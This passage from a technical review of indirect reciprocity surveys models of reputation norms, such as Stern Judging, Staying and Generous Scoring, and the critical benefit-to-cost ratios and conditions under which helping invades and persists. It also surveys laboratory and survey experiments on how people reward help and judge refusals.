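In a group of 50 people, with a 10% chance of meeting again and 5% of acts misread, reputation can sustain helping if the benefit-to-cost ratio is at least 1.31. Direct reciprocity alone would need a ratio of 10. Schmid and colleagues proved that, in the limit of rare errors, if neither Generous Scoring nor Generous Tit-for-Tat can sustain full cooperation, no other Nash equilibrium can.

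Glynatsi and colleagues give another example of an equalizer, Cautious Scoring. It treats good recipients as Generous Scoring does, but if the recipient is bad, observers always condemn a refusal and approve of help only with probability c/((1 − 2μ)b). As under Generous Scoring, helping brings back exactly c in every situation. But only half of the residents' encounters end in help, so with b = 3 and c = 1 they earn 1 instead of 1.94. Everyone who deviates also earns 1, so strategies can tie whether the population does well or poorly.

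### Generosity under the leading eight

Forgiveness might seem just as useful under more elaborate norms, but it can add to disagreement there. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Schmid and co-authors simulated 90 people: 30 followers of L1, 30 who always help and 30 who never do. They then made L1's followers generous in one of two ways. With generosity in judgement, they forgave 5% of the acts they would normally condemn. With generosity in action, they sometimes helped people they would normally refuse. Observers misread 5% of acts:

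| Followers of L1 | Consider one another bad | Consider people who never help good |
|---|---|---|
| Not generous | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Generous in judgement | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Generous in action | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Judging others generously backfired on both counts. If Clara alone forgives Dan, who never helps, she then helps him or condemns those who refuse him. Nobody else knows she has forgiven him, so her forgiveness has the same effect as another error. Even when nobody misread anything, L1's followers considered one another bad 4.1% of the time if they forgave, and never if they did not.

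Generosity in action did slightly better, probably because L1 approves of help to bad people as well as good ones, so observers can agree about an extra act of help. When strategies could evolve, generosity in judgement always reduced cooperation under the leading eight. Generosity in action raised cooperation in a few cases, but never to a high level in noisy conditions. Generous Scoring avoids the problem because one person's leniency towards Dan does not affect how that person judges others.

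### Reputations between good and bad

Another way to soften disagreement is to let reputations and help vary by degrees. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, Lee, Murase and Baek give each person a reputation between 0 and 1 and let donors provide any fraction of full help. They study small departures from a population in which everyone is fully good and helps fully.

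Suppose Anna gives slightly less than full help, and let Ay be the drop in her reputation for each unit of help withheld. If a fraction Ax of any loss of reputation carries over to the next judgement, the total loss builds up to Ay/(1 − Ax). Others respond by giving her By less for each unit of reputation she has lost. Anna saves c per unit and loses b times AyBy/(1 − Ax), so giving full help is better if

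b/c > (1 − Ax)/(AyBy).

For the leading eight, Ay = By = 1 and Ax = 0, so the condition is again b > c. If observers and donors respond less sharply, with Ay = 0.8 and By = 0.5, b/c must exceed 2.5. If half of any loss carries over, this threshold falls to 1.25.

Milder responses have an advantage, however, because they let disagreements die out. Let Az measure how much observers' approval of full help falls as the recipient's reputation gets worse. If donors pay no attention to their own reputation, small disagreements shrink when

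Ax + Az + AyBy < 1.

With Ax = 0, the two conditions together require b/c > 1/(1 − Az). If observers fully approve of helping people with slightly lowered reputations (Az = 0), any ratio above 1 can be enough for a suitably mild norm. If their approval falls half as fast as the recipient's reputation, b/c must exceed 2. Under Stern Judging, Az is 1, so no ratio satisfies both conditions. The judgement of help to people with lower reputations also separates the norms in the two-valued models, but the conditions here apply only to small disagreements and small deviations.

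### Stereotypes

People also agree more if they judge groups instead of individuals. In *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, Kawakatsu and colleagues model an observer who judges one random member of a group and applies that judgment to the whole group. Donors use this stereotype with probability p and the recipient's own reputation otherwise.

In a population of discriminators who follow Stern Judging, with two equal groups and 2% errors, the effect of using stereotypes depends on who shares which opinions. If the whole population shares stereotypes but people form opinions of individuals privately, using stereotypes increases help, even though they are inaccurate. Using stereotypes reduces help if individual reputations are more widely shared than stereotypes. Always using the more widely shared kind works better than mixing the two. When both kinds are private, p makes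 no difference.

More help does not mean a lower critical ratio, though. In a large group, one person's act has practically no effect on the stereotype, so a good name benefits its owner only when donors look up individual reputations. Its value is at most (1 − p)b, and b/c must be at least

1/((1 − p)(1 − 2μ)).

When 2% of judgements are reversed and donors use stereotypes half the time, the benefit-to-cost ratio needed to sustain helping rises to at least 2.08. If donors always use stereotypes, people who never help receive as much as anyone else in their group, so no ratio is high enough to keep them out.

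The amount of stereotyping that evolves may not be good for the population. The model includes a cost for looking up an individual's reputation, since this may take effort. When stereotypes are public and each look-up costs 0.3, discriminators would earn the most if they all relied on stereotypes, but selection can lead them to stop using them. When people share opinions only within their group or not at all, selection can instead favour stereotyping all the time. Stereotyping can then persist even where it reduces cooperation, and it leaves the population vulnerable to people who never help.

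## Whether helping can invade and spread

Above the critical ratio of benefit to cost, an established norm can keep out people who refuse to help. That doesn't explain how the norm became established. If people once helped nobody, the first discriminators had to do well while they were still rare.

### Why universal refusal persists

When nobody helps, a good reputation brings no benefit, so never helping is stable under every norm and at every b/c. Wei and colleagues point out that never contributing is likewise stable under any norm in their group game.

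A lone discriminator earns less than the refusers around her only if some of them have good names, either because of errors or because they have one under the norm. If every refuser had a bad name and nobody made mistakes, she would refuse everybody too and earn as much as the others.

The result also assumes that refusing costs nothing. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026), payoffs depend on the state of the environment, and refusing can cost more than helping. Discriminators can then invade even when they are very rare.

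### The share of discriminators it takes

Suppose a share x of the population are discriminators and the rest never help. Everyone judges others by Simple Standing or Stern Judging, reputations are public, and nobody makes mistakes. Let g be the share of the whole population with a good reputation.

When the recipient is bad, discriminators and defectors both refuse, and both have a good name afterwards. They differ only when the recipient is good, which happens in a fraction g of encounters. The discriminator then pays c and has a good name, while the defector pays nothing and has a bad one. Only discriminators reward a good name, so it is worth bx instead of b. On average, discriminators therefore earn

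g(bx − c)

more than defectors. They gain ground if x exceeds c/b, which is 20% at b/c = 5 and 67% at b/c = 1.5. (Scoring requires the same share if everyone knows every score and lives are long.)

With b = 5 and c = 1, the average payoffs from one turn in each role are:

| Share of discriminators | Share of people with a good name | Discriminator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | −0.03 | 0.24 |
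| 20% | 56% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 59% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 67% | 1.83 | 0.83 |

More than half the population has a good reputation even when nine people in ten never help, because defectors become bad by refusing to help a good person but become good again by refusing a bad one. When almost everyone is a defector, half of the defectors have a good reputation at any moment, so the first discriminators waste their help on them.

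Sasaki and colleagues showed that no second-order norm lets discriminators take over from a share below c/b. Their own norm, Staying, does. A defector who refuses a bad person learns nothing and gains nothing under Staying, so defectors stay bad except when an observer makes a mistake. The required share is

μc/((1 − μe)(1 − 2μ)(b − c)),

which vanishes as misjudgements become rare. At b/c = 1.5, with both kinds of error at 1%, discriminators need about 2% of the population under Staying and more than two thirds under Simple Standing or Stern Judging. At b/c = 5 they need only about 0.3% under Staying.

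This is because the leading eight assign different reputations to a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient. The donor stays bad under L1, L2 (Consistent Standing), L7 (Staying) and L8 (Judging), and becomes good under the other four. Established helpers rarely face this case, but it is common among defectors, so norms with the same critical ratio can differ greatly in how easily they get started.

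### Starting in a cluster

Discriminators can also start from a smaller share of the population if they meet one another more often than they would by chance, perhaps because they live close together. Suppose a discriminator meets another discriminator with probability r, however rare discriminators are in the population, and otherwise meets a defector.

Under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, such a discriminator receives rb on average. She helps every discriminator she meets and half of the defectors, which costs her c(1 + r)/2. Defectors earn practically nothing, so discriminators spread if

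r > 1/(2b/c − 1).

The clustering r that discriminators need is 11% at b/c = 5, 33% at b/c = 2 and 50% at b/c = 1.5. People who help everybody would need r to exceed c/b, as in Hamilton's rule, which is 20% at b/c = 5. Discriminators need less clustering because they refuse to help half of the defectors. Under Staying without errors, they refuse to help any defectors, so any amount of clustering is enough.

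Helping can also start more easily in a small group because it needs fewer discriminators. At b/c = 5, four are enough in a group of ten, while a population of 1,000 needs about 200. Four out of ten is a larger share, since nobody can receive help from themselves, but four discriminators are far more likely than 200 to appear together by chance.

Helping therefore more plausibly begins with acts that have a high benefit and a low cost, such as giving spare food to someone who is starving. Once helping is common, a norm such as Stern Judging can sustain it at b/c = 1.5, but reaching that point from universal refusal takes either a large majority of discriminators or very strong clustering.

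### What unconditional helpers change

Unconditional helpers give as much to defectors as to discriminators, so they don't affect which of the two earns more. Discriminators still have to make up more than c/b of the whole population to earn more than defectors. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, discriminators also earn more than unconditional helpers whenever some people have bad reputations.

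This can rescue a population that starts below the required share. One example is Simple Standing at b/c = 5 without errors, in a population that starts with 15% discriminators, 65% unconditional helpers and 20% defectors. In the equations of Sasaki and colleagues, defectors spread at first, mostly at the expense of unconditional helpers. Discriminators also gain on the unconditional helpers, and once they pass 20% they drive the defectors out. If the population instead starts with 5% discriminators and 75% unconditional helpers, defectors take over.

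In some models, unconditional helpers don't disappear. *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019) lets donors see a record of past actions instead of a reputation. A donor sees what the recipient did last time and what the recipient's partner in that interaction had done the time before, so there are four possible records and 16 strategies. Intended help sometimes fails, and donors misread records with the same probability.

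Universal refusal is again stable at any ratio. Apart from that, Gaudeul and colleagues found only two stable outcomes, both of them mixtures. When errors are very rare, they are:

| b/c | Who is present |
|---|---|
| above 5 | people who always help, and people who refuse only those who refused a helper |
| between 2 and 5 | the same two types, people who refuse only those who refused a refuser, and people who refuse anyone who refused |
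| below 2 | no stable mixture with helping |

Above a ratio of 5, the two types coexist. Discriminators save c when they turn away someone who refused to help a helper. But they sometimes misread a helpful person's record, refuse them by mistake and are then refused by other discriminators. The more discriminators there are, the more help they lose through such a mistake, and the better it is to help everybody. With very rare errors, the formulas of Gaudeul and colleagues put the share of discriminators at 4/(b/c − 1), which is 21% at b/c = 20, 44% at b/c = 10 and 100% at b/c = 5.

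When b/c is below 5, it is also advantageous to refuse people whose own refusals were justified, so the two other types appear. At b/c = 2.5, two thirds of the population refuse someone who refused a helper, and one third refuse someone who refused a refuser. Unconditional helpers can make up anything from almost none to a third of the population. A rare defector mostly refuses helpful people, so two thirds of donors refuse to help him. This share falls with b/c, and at b/c = 2 it reaches one half, which is too low to make defecting unprofitable. With 5% errors, the two boundaries rise from 2 and 5 to about 2.3 and 5.5.

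Because these mixtures are stable, a society can contain many people who help everybody without heading toward collapse, unlike under Scoring, where the mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers collapsed. Their stability doesn't make them any easier to reach from universal refusal.

### Tribes with different norms

*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* criticises the standard models for imposing the same norm on everybody, although experiments show that people's norms vary. If norms can spread too, one that makes its followers better off may displace the others.

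Pacheco and colleagues simulated 64 tribes of 64 people. Each tribe had one of the 256 third-order assessment rules, with public reputations, and its members could use any of the 16 action rules. In each generation, everyone in a tribe met everyone else once, and members with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. When tribes occasionally came into conflict, the loser's norm shifted towards the winner's, one verdict at a time, and a few of the winners replaced members of the losing tribe. The cost of helping was 1, and there were 500 simulations of 10,000 generations for each of several values of the benefit, b.

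Stern Judging emerged whether tribes won by having a higher average payoff, by outlasting the other in a war of attrition or in some other way. The form of conflict affected only how quickly it emerged. The winning norm ignored the donor's previous reputation, although third-order rules, which can take it into account, were available.

Pacheco and colleagues identified the winning norm one verdict at a time, choosing whichever verdict had become nearly universal in more than half of the runs. This is weaker than showing that most runs ended with the complete norm. The tribes also competed directly, which favours any norm that makes a whole tribe rich. But Simple Standing makes a tribe of discriminators just as rich, so wealth alone can't explain why Stern Judging won. Stern Judging probably won because it judges people who help the bad more harshly, which limits the number of unconditional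 helpers whom defectors can exploit.

Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, found the same weakness in Simple Standing without any conflict between groups. They calculated how often people help in populations of 5 to 130, the size of many hunter-gatherer communities, when strategies spread by imitation and chance. They set b/c to 5, 8% of intended help failed, and reputations were public but misperceived 1% of the time. Besides discriminators, defectors and unconditional helpers, they included people who help only those with bad reputations.

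Stern Judging led to the most help at every population size. Simple Standing led to less help in small populations and caught up only in large ones. Discriminators resisted invasion under both norms, but under Simple Standing a small population could drift to unconditional helping and then to universal refusal. Failed attempts to help reduced this problem because they gave discriminators some bad recipients to refuse.

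Under Stern Judging, the population spent about half its time with everyone helping only people with bad reputations. Everyone had a bad reputation in this state, so everyone helped. The norm is symmetrical, so swapping the labels "good" and "bad" changes nothing. Stern Judging therefore gives a population two ways out of universal refusal, while other norms give one, though part of its lead in these results depends on whether people would really use the labels in reverse. Stern Judging kept its lead when Santos and colleagues varied the errors, the strength of selection and the population size.

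### Two thousand norms without agreement

Public reputations give Stern Judging a large advantage. Murase and Hilbe (2024) removed that advantage in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* by using a model in which everyone watched every act but judged it privately. Any of the 2,080 distinct third-order norms could compete. For each pair of norms, they simulated every possible mixture in a population of 50, which took about 550 million simulations of a million encounters each.

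Each norm first competed only with people who always help and people who never do, at b/c = 5 with 1% of judgements reversed. Simple Standing hardly ever established itself, although it can be evolutionarily stable under private assessment. A single follower had almost no chance of taking over a population of defectors, because defectors gained good reputations by refusing to help one another. L1, under which such defectors keep their bad reputations, could take over, and L2 and L7 also did well.

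When all 2,080 norms competed, people helped in fewer than 20% of encounters. With second-order norms alone, helping hardly evolved. L1, L2 and L7 displaced defectors, but then unconditional helpers invaded, sometimes by way of other norms such as Simple Standing, and defectors returned. This agrees with Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's stability analysis, in which L1, Simple Standing and L7 can resist unconditional helpers only when b/c is below about 2. Raising b/c to 5 therefore makes it harder for discriminators to persist, even though it helps them get started.

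Murase and Hilbe then divided the population into many groups of 50. People played only within their group and mostly imitated its members, but occasionally copied someone from another group. With third-order norms, nearly everybody ended up helping over a wide range of benefits and error rates. In one typical run, at b/c = 3 with 2% errors, most groups at first refused to help anyone, and then more and more switched to L1 or a close variant.

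Dividing a population into groups helps in two ways. First, a group that has found a good norm earns more than its neighbours, so outsiders copy it. Second, a few groups of defectors always survive, and because defectors soon take over groups of unconditional helpers, unconditional helping can't spread everywhere. This variety lasts only if there are enough groups. Even in a divided population, people tended to help less than half of the time when only second-order norms were available. A higher benefit didn't always produce more help either, especially when errors were frequent, and Murase and Hilbe could not trace this to any particular norm.

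Stern Judging won in the 2006 model of competing tribes but was ineffective here. The two results are compatible because members of each tribe agreed on reputations, whereas members of these groups did not. Murase and Hilbe make the same point about *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, in which group members share their opinions by gossip and evolution again favours Stern Judging. Which norm spreads therefore depends on how well people agree about reputations, but competition between groups helps it spread in both kinds of model.

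### Local news and shared contacts

People may also be divided by whom they know rather than by group membership. In *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, Podder, Righi and Takács (2021) placed followers of each of the leading eight on random networks with defectors, at b/c = 2. Anyone could meet anyone, but in some simulations donors had to ask one of the recipient's neighbours about the recipient's reputation. People imitated either the best-performing strategy in the whole population or their most successful neighbour.

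The four norms that let defectors regain a good reputation by refusing to help one another were again the weakest. They began to fail when 25% of the population were defectors at the start, or 40% if people imitated only their neighbours. The other four survived even when a large majority were defectors. By the formula c/b, Simple Standing and Stern Judging should fail at b/c = 2 once defectors exceed half the population, and Podder and colleagues place the collapse between 25% and 50% for population-wide imitation.

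Imitating neighbours usually helped cooperation because only a few people at a time could copy a successful defector. Relying on neighbours for news did little harm if those neighbours saw enough acts. With local news and population-wide imitation, the four weaker norms failed when neighbours witnessed fewer than a quarter of acts and sustained almost full cooperation when they witnessed more than 40%. These tests covered invasion only by defectors, not the slow invasion by unconditional helpers that undid cooperation in Murase and Hilbe's single population.

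*The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (2017) reports that the number of neighbours also affects how large b must be before Stern Judging or Simple Standing leads to full cooperation, and concludes that sparse networks favour helping more than dense ones.

In *A Dominant Social Comparison Heuristic Unites Alternative Mechanisms for the Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, Whitaker, Colombo and colleagues (2016) found that helping could start from a much smaller share of discriminators than c/b. In their simulations, reputations ran from −5 to 5, and discriminators helped anyone whose reputation was at least as good as their own. At b/c = 4, the formula for two-valued reputations requires 25% discriminators. Yet 10 discriminators in a population of 100 eliminated all defectors in about 99% of runs, under versions of both standing and judging. Image scoring needed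 more than 40 for a similar result. The low share is probably enough because nobody in this model gains points by refusing, so defectors can't improve their reputations by refusing to help one another.

Whitaker and colleagues also split the population into as many as five groups. Under image scoring at b/c = 10, people helped more as the number of groups rose and as more of each generation had parents from their own group. But when all parents came from the same group as their offspring, helping dropped sharply, because a group that lost its discriminators by chance could never regain them. Under standing, dividing the population made little difference. Occasional copying between groups in Murase and Hilbe's model serves the same purpose as having a few parents from other groups in this one.

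Another way to use a network is to trust only shared acquaintances, which sociologists call social closure. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Righi and Takács, 2018) compared people who ask a contact they share with the partner with those who ask any of the partner's contacts. In networks of 240 people, those who relied on shared contacts won in most cases. Stern Judging always died out, probably because everybody's first acts were random and this norm amplified the resulting confusion. If people could remember how each partner had treated them, direct reciprocity beat all of these strategies.

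These results don't translate into a critical ratio because Righi and Takács used a general prisoner's dilemma, in which helping has no single cost. Refusing gains 2 if the partner helps and 1 if the partner refuses. The results do suggest that a small circle of mutual acquaintances is a good place for reputations to begin, although people in such a circle may not need reputations at all.

### Restraint before help

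Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, in *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation*, propose that reputation first restrained people from harming one another and only later rewarded help. They see a chicken-and-egg problem in the usual account. A good reputation is valuable only if people can lose it, and under norms for helping they lose it by doing nothing. For inaction to damage a reputation, a community must already agree on who had an opportunity to help and what it means to let one pass, whereas theft is much easier to notice.

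In the model, people have chances to steal. The thief gains T and the victim loses D. Stealing from someone with a good reputation ruins the thief's own, but stealing from someone with a bad reputation has no effect on it. Doing nothing also leaves a person's reputation unchanged.

Let x be the share of people who steal only from those with a bad name, while the rest steal from everybody. If mistakes are rare, the restrained people have good names and the others don't. A restrained person gives up T on meeting another restrained person, and in return is spared a loss of D. This happens with probability x, so restrained people earn

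x(D − T)

more than indiscriminate thieves. If theft does more damage than it brings in, restraint can spread from any share, however small. Stealing from the old, the sick or the injured would often meet that condition.

Under Staying without errors, discriminators earn x(b − c) more than defectors, which has the same form. The easy start is therefore not unique to harm. It occurs because wrongdoers cannot clear their names by mistreating one another, which can also be true under a norm for helping. The theft model differs in that observers need to notice only acts, not missed opportunities.

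Bhui and colleagues then let people improve their names by paying c for something the community values, such as contributing to a feast. Let ρ be the share of occasions on which people can contribute rather than steal. If errors are rare and people meet at random, restrained contributors resist people who steal and never contribute when

(D − T)/c > ρ/(1 − ρ),

and resist people who steal but do contribute when

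D/T > 1/(1 − ρ).

With D = 4, T = 1 and c = 2, the first condition allows ρ up to 60% and the second up to 75%. Above these limits, too little theft remains for a bad reputation to do enough harm. Neither condition includes the contribution's value to others, so the threat of theft could also sustain a useless custom. If contributors tend to meet one another, beneficial customs become easier to sustain than useless ones.

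In a third stage, people come to expect contributions, and failing to contribute damages a person's reputation. When there are errors, this expectation makes the arrangement harder to sustain, because contributors sometimes lose their good reputations by mistake, but the contributions that survive have to be more valuable. Bhui and colleagues suggest that punishment by theft may in this way have helped norms of helping develop and then been replaced by them.

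They describe a present-day parallel on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where villagers work together on communal projects. According to the researchers' interviews, someone who repeatedly fails to contribute becomes the subject of gossip, and others, often people with an old grudge, may steal that person's crops. The village would normally investigate a theft but overlooks this one. The example shows that tolerated theft can enforce contributions in a community that already has elaborate norms of cooperation, but not that restraint came before help in human evolution.

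## Experiments on costs, benefits and the norms people use

Laboratory experiments can check whether people help more when b/c is higher, and which norm they use to judge one another. The first check doesn't quite test the critical ratio. In the models, helping collapses below that ratio and survives above it, but raising b/c further doesn't make the followers of a norm help more often. Real people might help more at a high ratio simply because helping costs them little.

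### Cheaper help, with and without reputations

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, paid 192 students at Penn State University to play 14 rounds of a helping game. No two students met more than once. The donor could keep a sum c or give it up, in which case the recipient got $1.25. The sum was 25 cents for half of the students and 75 cents for the other half, so b/c was 5 or 1.67. The experiment also varied what donors knew about the recipient:

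| What donors knew | Help at b/c = 5 | Help at b/c = 1.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 19% |
| What the recipient did at their last turn as donor | 58% or 69% | 30% or 43% |
| The same, and what that turn's recipient had done before | 86% | 46% |

In the middle row, the lower figure is for recipients who had refused and the higher one for recipients who had helped. The bottom row comes from a later recalculation by Gaudeul and colleagues.

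When donors know nothing, nobody can earn a reputation, and the 1998 threshold of 1/q is infinite. Donors still helped in three quarters of encounters when helping cost them 25 cents. Lowering the cost raised helping by 56 percentage points without information and by 40 points with the fullest information. Some donors were passing on help they had received. At the lower benefit-to-cost ratio and without information, 39% helped if someone had helped them the last time they were a recipient, compared with 12% otherwise.

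At b/c = 1.67, each additional piece of information increased helping, but at b/c = 5, knowing only the recipient's last act did not.

The earlier *Social status and group norms* (Seinen and Schram, 2006) also varied the gain from helping. Donors saw up to six of the recipient's past decisions and helped very often when the gain was large. Bolton and colleagues doubted that indirect reciprocity explained all of this. The same people met repeatedly, so some may have been returning favours directly, even though the experimenters had led them to believe that their group was twice its real size.

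Gaudeul and colleagues tested their model on 168 people in Göttingen in 2017. Helping gave the recipient €2.50 and cost the donor €0.50 or €1, so the benefit was 5 or 2.5 times the cost. Participants played 11 rounds with a new partner each time, without knowing when the game would end. From the third round on, donors knew the recipient's last act and the previous act of the person it affected. Donors helped in 78% of encounters when the ratio was 5 and in 68% when it was 2.5.

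The model predicts that nobody will help if b/c is 2 or less. Gaudeul and colleagues consider the low rate of helping at 1.67 in the American experiment consistent with this, but that rate was 46%, which is far from zero and more than twice the rate without information. Helping might have collapsed in a longer game. In 10 of the 12 American sessions, helping was lowest in the final round, when a good reputation had no further use. Participants knew from the start which round would be the last.

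### What a good record earned

A more direct comparison with theory uses the extra help that people received for having helped. Suppose that a donor who helps is more likely, by d, to receive help at the next turn as recipient. Helping then earns db and costs c, so it pays if b/c exceeds 1/d. In both experiments the donor's next decision replaced the old record, so the helping rates give these estimates:

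| Experiment and information | Actual b/c | Help for those who last helped | Help for those who last refused | Break-even b/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolton and colleagues, last act only | 5 | 69% | 58% | 9.4 |
| Bolton and colleagues, last act only | 1.67 | 43% | 30% | 7.6 |
| Bolton and colleagues, fuller information | 5 | 90% | 57% | 3.1 |
| Bolton and colleagues, fuller information | 1.67 | 60% | 31% | 3.4 |
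| Gaudeul and colleagues | 5 | 86% | 48% | 2.6 |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 2.5 | 79% | 43% | 2.7 |

Helpers recovered the cost of helping only at b/c = 5 with the fuller information, though they came close at 2.5. If everyone were a discriminator, d and the break-even ratio would both be near 1. But many people in these experiments helped or refused regardless of what the recipient had done, which made a good record less valuable. A good record also loses value in the models when discriminators are only a fraction of the population.

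These estimates are probably too low, because generous groups have both more good records and more help, which makes a good record look more valuable than it is. Bolton and colleagues found that each additional gift left the donor about 9 cents worse off, averaged over their whole experiment. The gift would otherwise have cost the donor 50 cents, but reputation and other people's generosity returned most of that.

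### Donors with nothing to gain

A donor who helps a helpful person may want to reward that person or to look good. To tell the two apart, Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, gave only half of their participants a reputation at any one time. Eighty students in Zurich played 80 rounds in groups of 16, with b = 15 and c = 6 points, a ratio of 2.5. Each had a public score for half of the session, which told donors how often they had helped in their last five turns. In the other half their score was private. Donors helped at these rates:

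| | Recipient with a public score | Recipient with a private score |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor with a public score** | 74% | 69% |
| **Donor with a private score** | 37% | 32% |

Donors helped about twice as often when they had a reputation to protect. Yet almost a third of encounters ended in help when the donor could gain no reputation and knew nothing about the recipient. Donors with private scores also helped more if the recipient had a high public score, so some people reward helpfulness without expecting anything back. (They may still have cared what the experimenters thought of them, as Engelmann and Fischbacher acknowledge.)

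For people with public scores, Engelmann and Fischbacher calculated the average net return from maintaining each score. The helping rates in the middle column follow from those returns:

| Times helped in the last five turns | Chance of receiving help | Net return per round, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.39 |
| 4 | 64% | 2.42 |
| 5 | 66% | 1.92 |

The most profitable score, 4, was also the most common. Refusing once in five turns hardly reduced the help a person received, but a second refusal reduced it considerably. Donors could therefore occasionally refuse a bad recipient without losing much help, as under tolerant scoring. If donors responded to scores the same way at other values of b/c, helping four times in five would earn more than helping once in five when b/c is above about 1.2, and more than always helping when b/c is below about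 15.

Not everyone discriminated between recipients with high and low scores. Of the 80 participants, 20 never helped while their own score was private but did help while it was public, and 12 of these showed no clear preference for recipients with high scores. Leimar and Hammerstein had predicted that such people would invade a population of image scorers. Participants who responded strongly to having a public score and did not discriminate earned 23% more than their session's average. Those who discriminated but responded weakly or not at all earned 31% less than average.

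Engelmann and Fischbacher infer that the first type would eventually drive out the others and undermine cooperation. But part of the gap in earnings comes from their design. Everyone's score was private for half of the session, when helping brought no return through reputation, so anyone who kept helping then was bound to earn less. The gap might be much smaller if everyone's acts were always public.

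### Whether people excuse a justified refusal

The first laboratory test of image scoring could not distinguish it from rival norms. The experiment involved 79 students who did not know one another's identities, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *‘Science’: An Evolutionary Explanation of Giving* (2000). *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) reported that donors gave more often to people who had been generous to others. Followers of Scoring, Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Shunning would all do this.

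In 2001 Milinski and co-authors created a situation where Scoring and standing lead to different verdicts. According to the review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, they placed a secretly instructed "NO-player" in every group. Someone who refuses to help this player deserves blame under Scoring but not under standing. In one condition, donors saw only what a recipient had done. In the other, they also saw how the recipient's own partners had behaved, so they could recognise a justified refusal. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, report that the extra information made no difference. Milinski and co-authors suggested that standing requires people to remember too much.

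The two experiments with fuller information allow a similar comparison. These are the rates at which donors helped, depending on what the recipient had last done and to whom:

| Recipient's last act | Bolton and colleagues, b/c = 5 | Bolton and colleagues, b/c = 1.67 | Gaudeul and colleagues, b/c = 5 | Gaudeul and colleagues, b/c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a helper | 91% | 66% | 86% | 82% |
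| Helped a refuser | 80% | 49% | 85% | 69% |
| Refused a refuser | 75% | 32% | 49% | 40% |
| Refused a helper | 50% | 29% | 47% | 47% |

In the American experiment, donors seemed to excuse people who had refused to help a refuser, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the 75% and 50% in the first column rest on only about 17 decisions in total. In the Göttingen experiment, which had far more observations, donors gave no more help to people whose refusals were justified than to people whose refusals were not.

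The averages hide disagreement, though. Gaudeul and colleagues also asked participants how they would treat each of the four kinds of recipient. In the last round, 84 people at each ratio answered as follows:

| Strategy | People at b/c = 5 | People at b/c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Help everybody | 23 | 25 |
| Refuse anyone who refused | 21 | 25 |
| Refuse only those who refused a helper | 11 | 5 |
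| Refuse only those who refused a refuser | 13 | 6 |
| Refuse everybody | 6 | 12 |
| Other | 10 | 11 |

People in the third and fourth rows pay attention to whom the recipient refused, but they draw opposite conclusions, so their choices cancel out in the averages. The first four strategies make up the stable mixture in the model. Between 73% and 85% of participants used one of them, depending on the round and the ratio, and Gaudeul and colleagues regard this as strong support for indirect reciprocity. But these four are the only strategies that help everyone who helped last time, so the high share mainly shows that most people reward help, whoever received it. It is weaker evidence of how they view refusals.

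Because donors ignored justification on average, participants faced much the same incentives as under Scoring. At b/c = 5, helping a helper instead of refusing raised a person's chance of receiving help from 47% to 86%, which was worth €0.98. Helping a refuser raised it from 49% to 85%, which was worth €0.90. Both exceed the €0.50 cost of helping, so the most profitable policy was to help everybody. At b/c = 2.5, helping cost €1 and the two values were €0.88 and €0.73, but both come to about €1.20 if calculated from the answers about hypothetical recipients in the fifth round, so neither helping nor refusing was clearly more profitable.

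Other experiments let donors decide whether to find out if a recipient's past behaviour was justified. In *Reputation based cooperation*, Swakman and co-authors (2016) charged for this information. Some participants bought it, and they were more willing to help someone who had refused a bad recipient than someone who had refused a good one. But when the recipient had helped, donors did not use the extra information. Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*. Most people looked at both the recipient's past action and whether it was justified, but once they saw that the recipient had helped, they helped too, regardless of who had received that help.

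Tateishi and Imada also review an experiment by Ule and co-authors in which donors could help, do nothing or pay to harm the recipient. Among people whose help depended on the recipient's record, those who considered only what the recipient had done were about twice as common as those who also considered whom the recipient had done it to.

### What people say about donors

In a survey by Yamamoto and co-authors (2020), participants judged donors who were described to them. They approved of helping both good and bad recipients, disapproved of refusing good ones, and were neutral about refusing bad ones. In an earlier survey by Mashima and Takahashi, people judged refusing bad recipients positively. They considered helping a bad recipient more generous than helping a good one, but less appropriate.

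Tateishi and Imada asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). The donors could give away money that then tripled in value, so b/c was 3. In their own last five turns as donor, recipients had given either every time (good) or never (bad). People rated donors 16 points lower for refusing a good recipient than for refusing a bad one, and 4 points higher for helping a good recipient than for helping a bad one. As in the 2020 study, they rated refusing a bad recipient as neither good nor bad.

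The researchers also assigned participants to one of two groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. They expected people to pay more attention to the recipient's reputation when judging members of their own group. They found this only for donors who helped, where the recipient's reputation made 6 points more difference within the participant's own group than within the other.

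None of the standard two-valued norms has a neutral verdict, but a rule that involves chance can approximate one. Suppose observers approve of all help, condemn anyone who refuses a good recipient, and excuse the refusal of a bad one with probability p. If reputations are public and errors are rare, helping a good recipient earns b on average and helping a bad one earns (1 − p)b. Discriminating is therefore the best policy if

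1 < b/c < 1/(1 − p).

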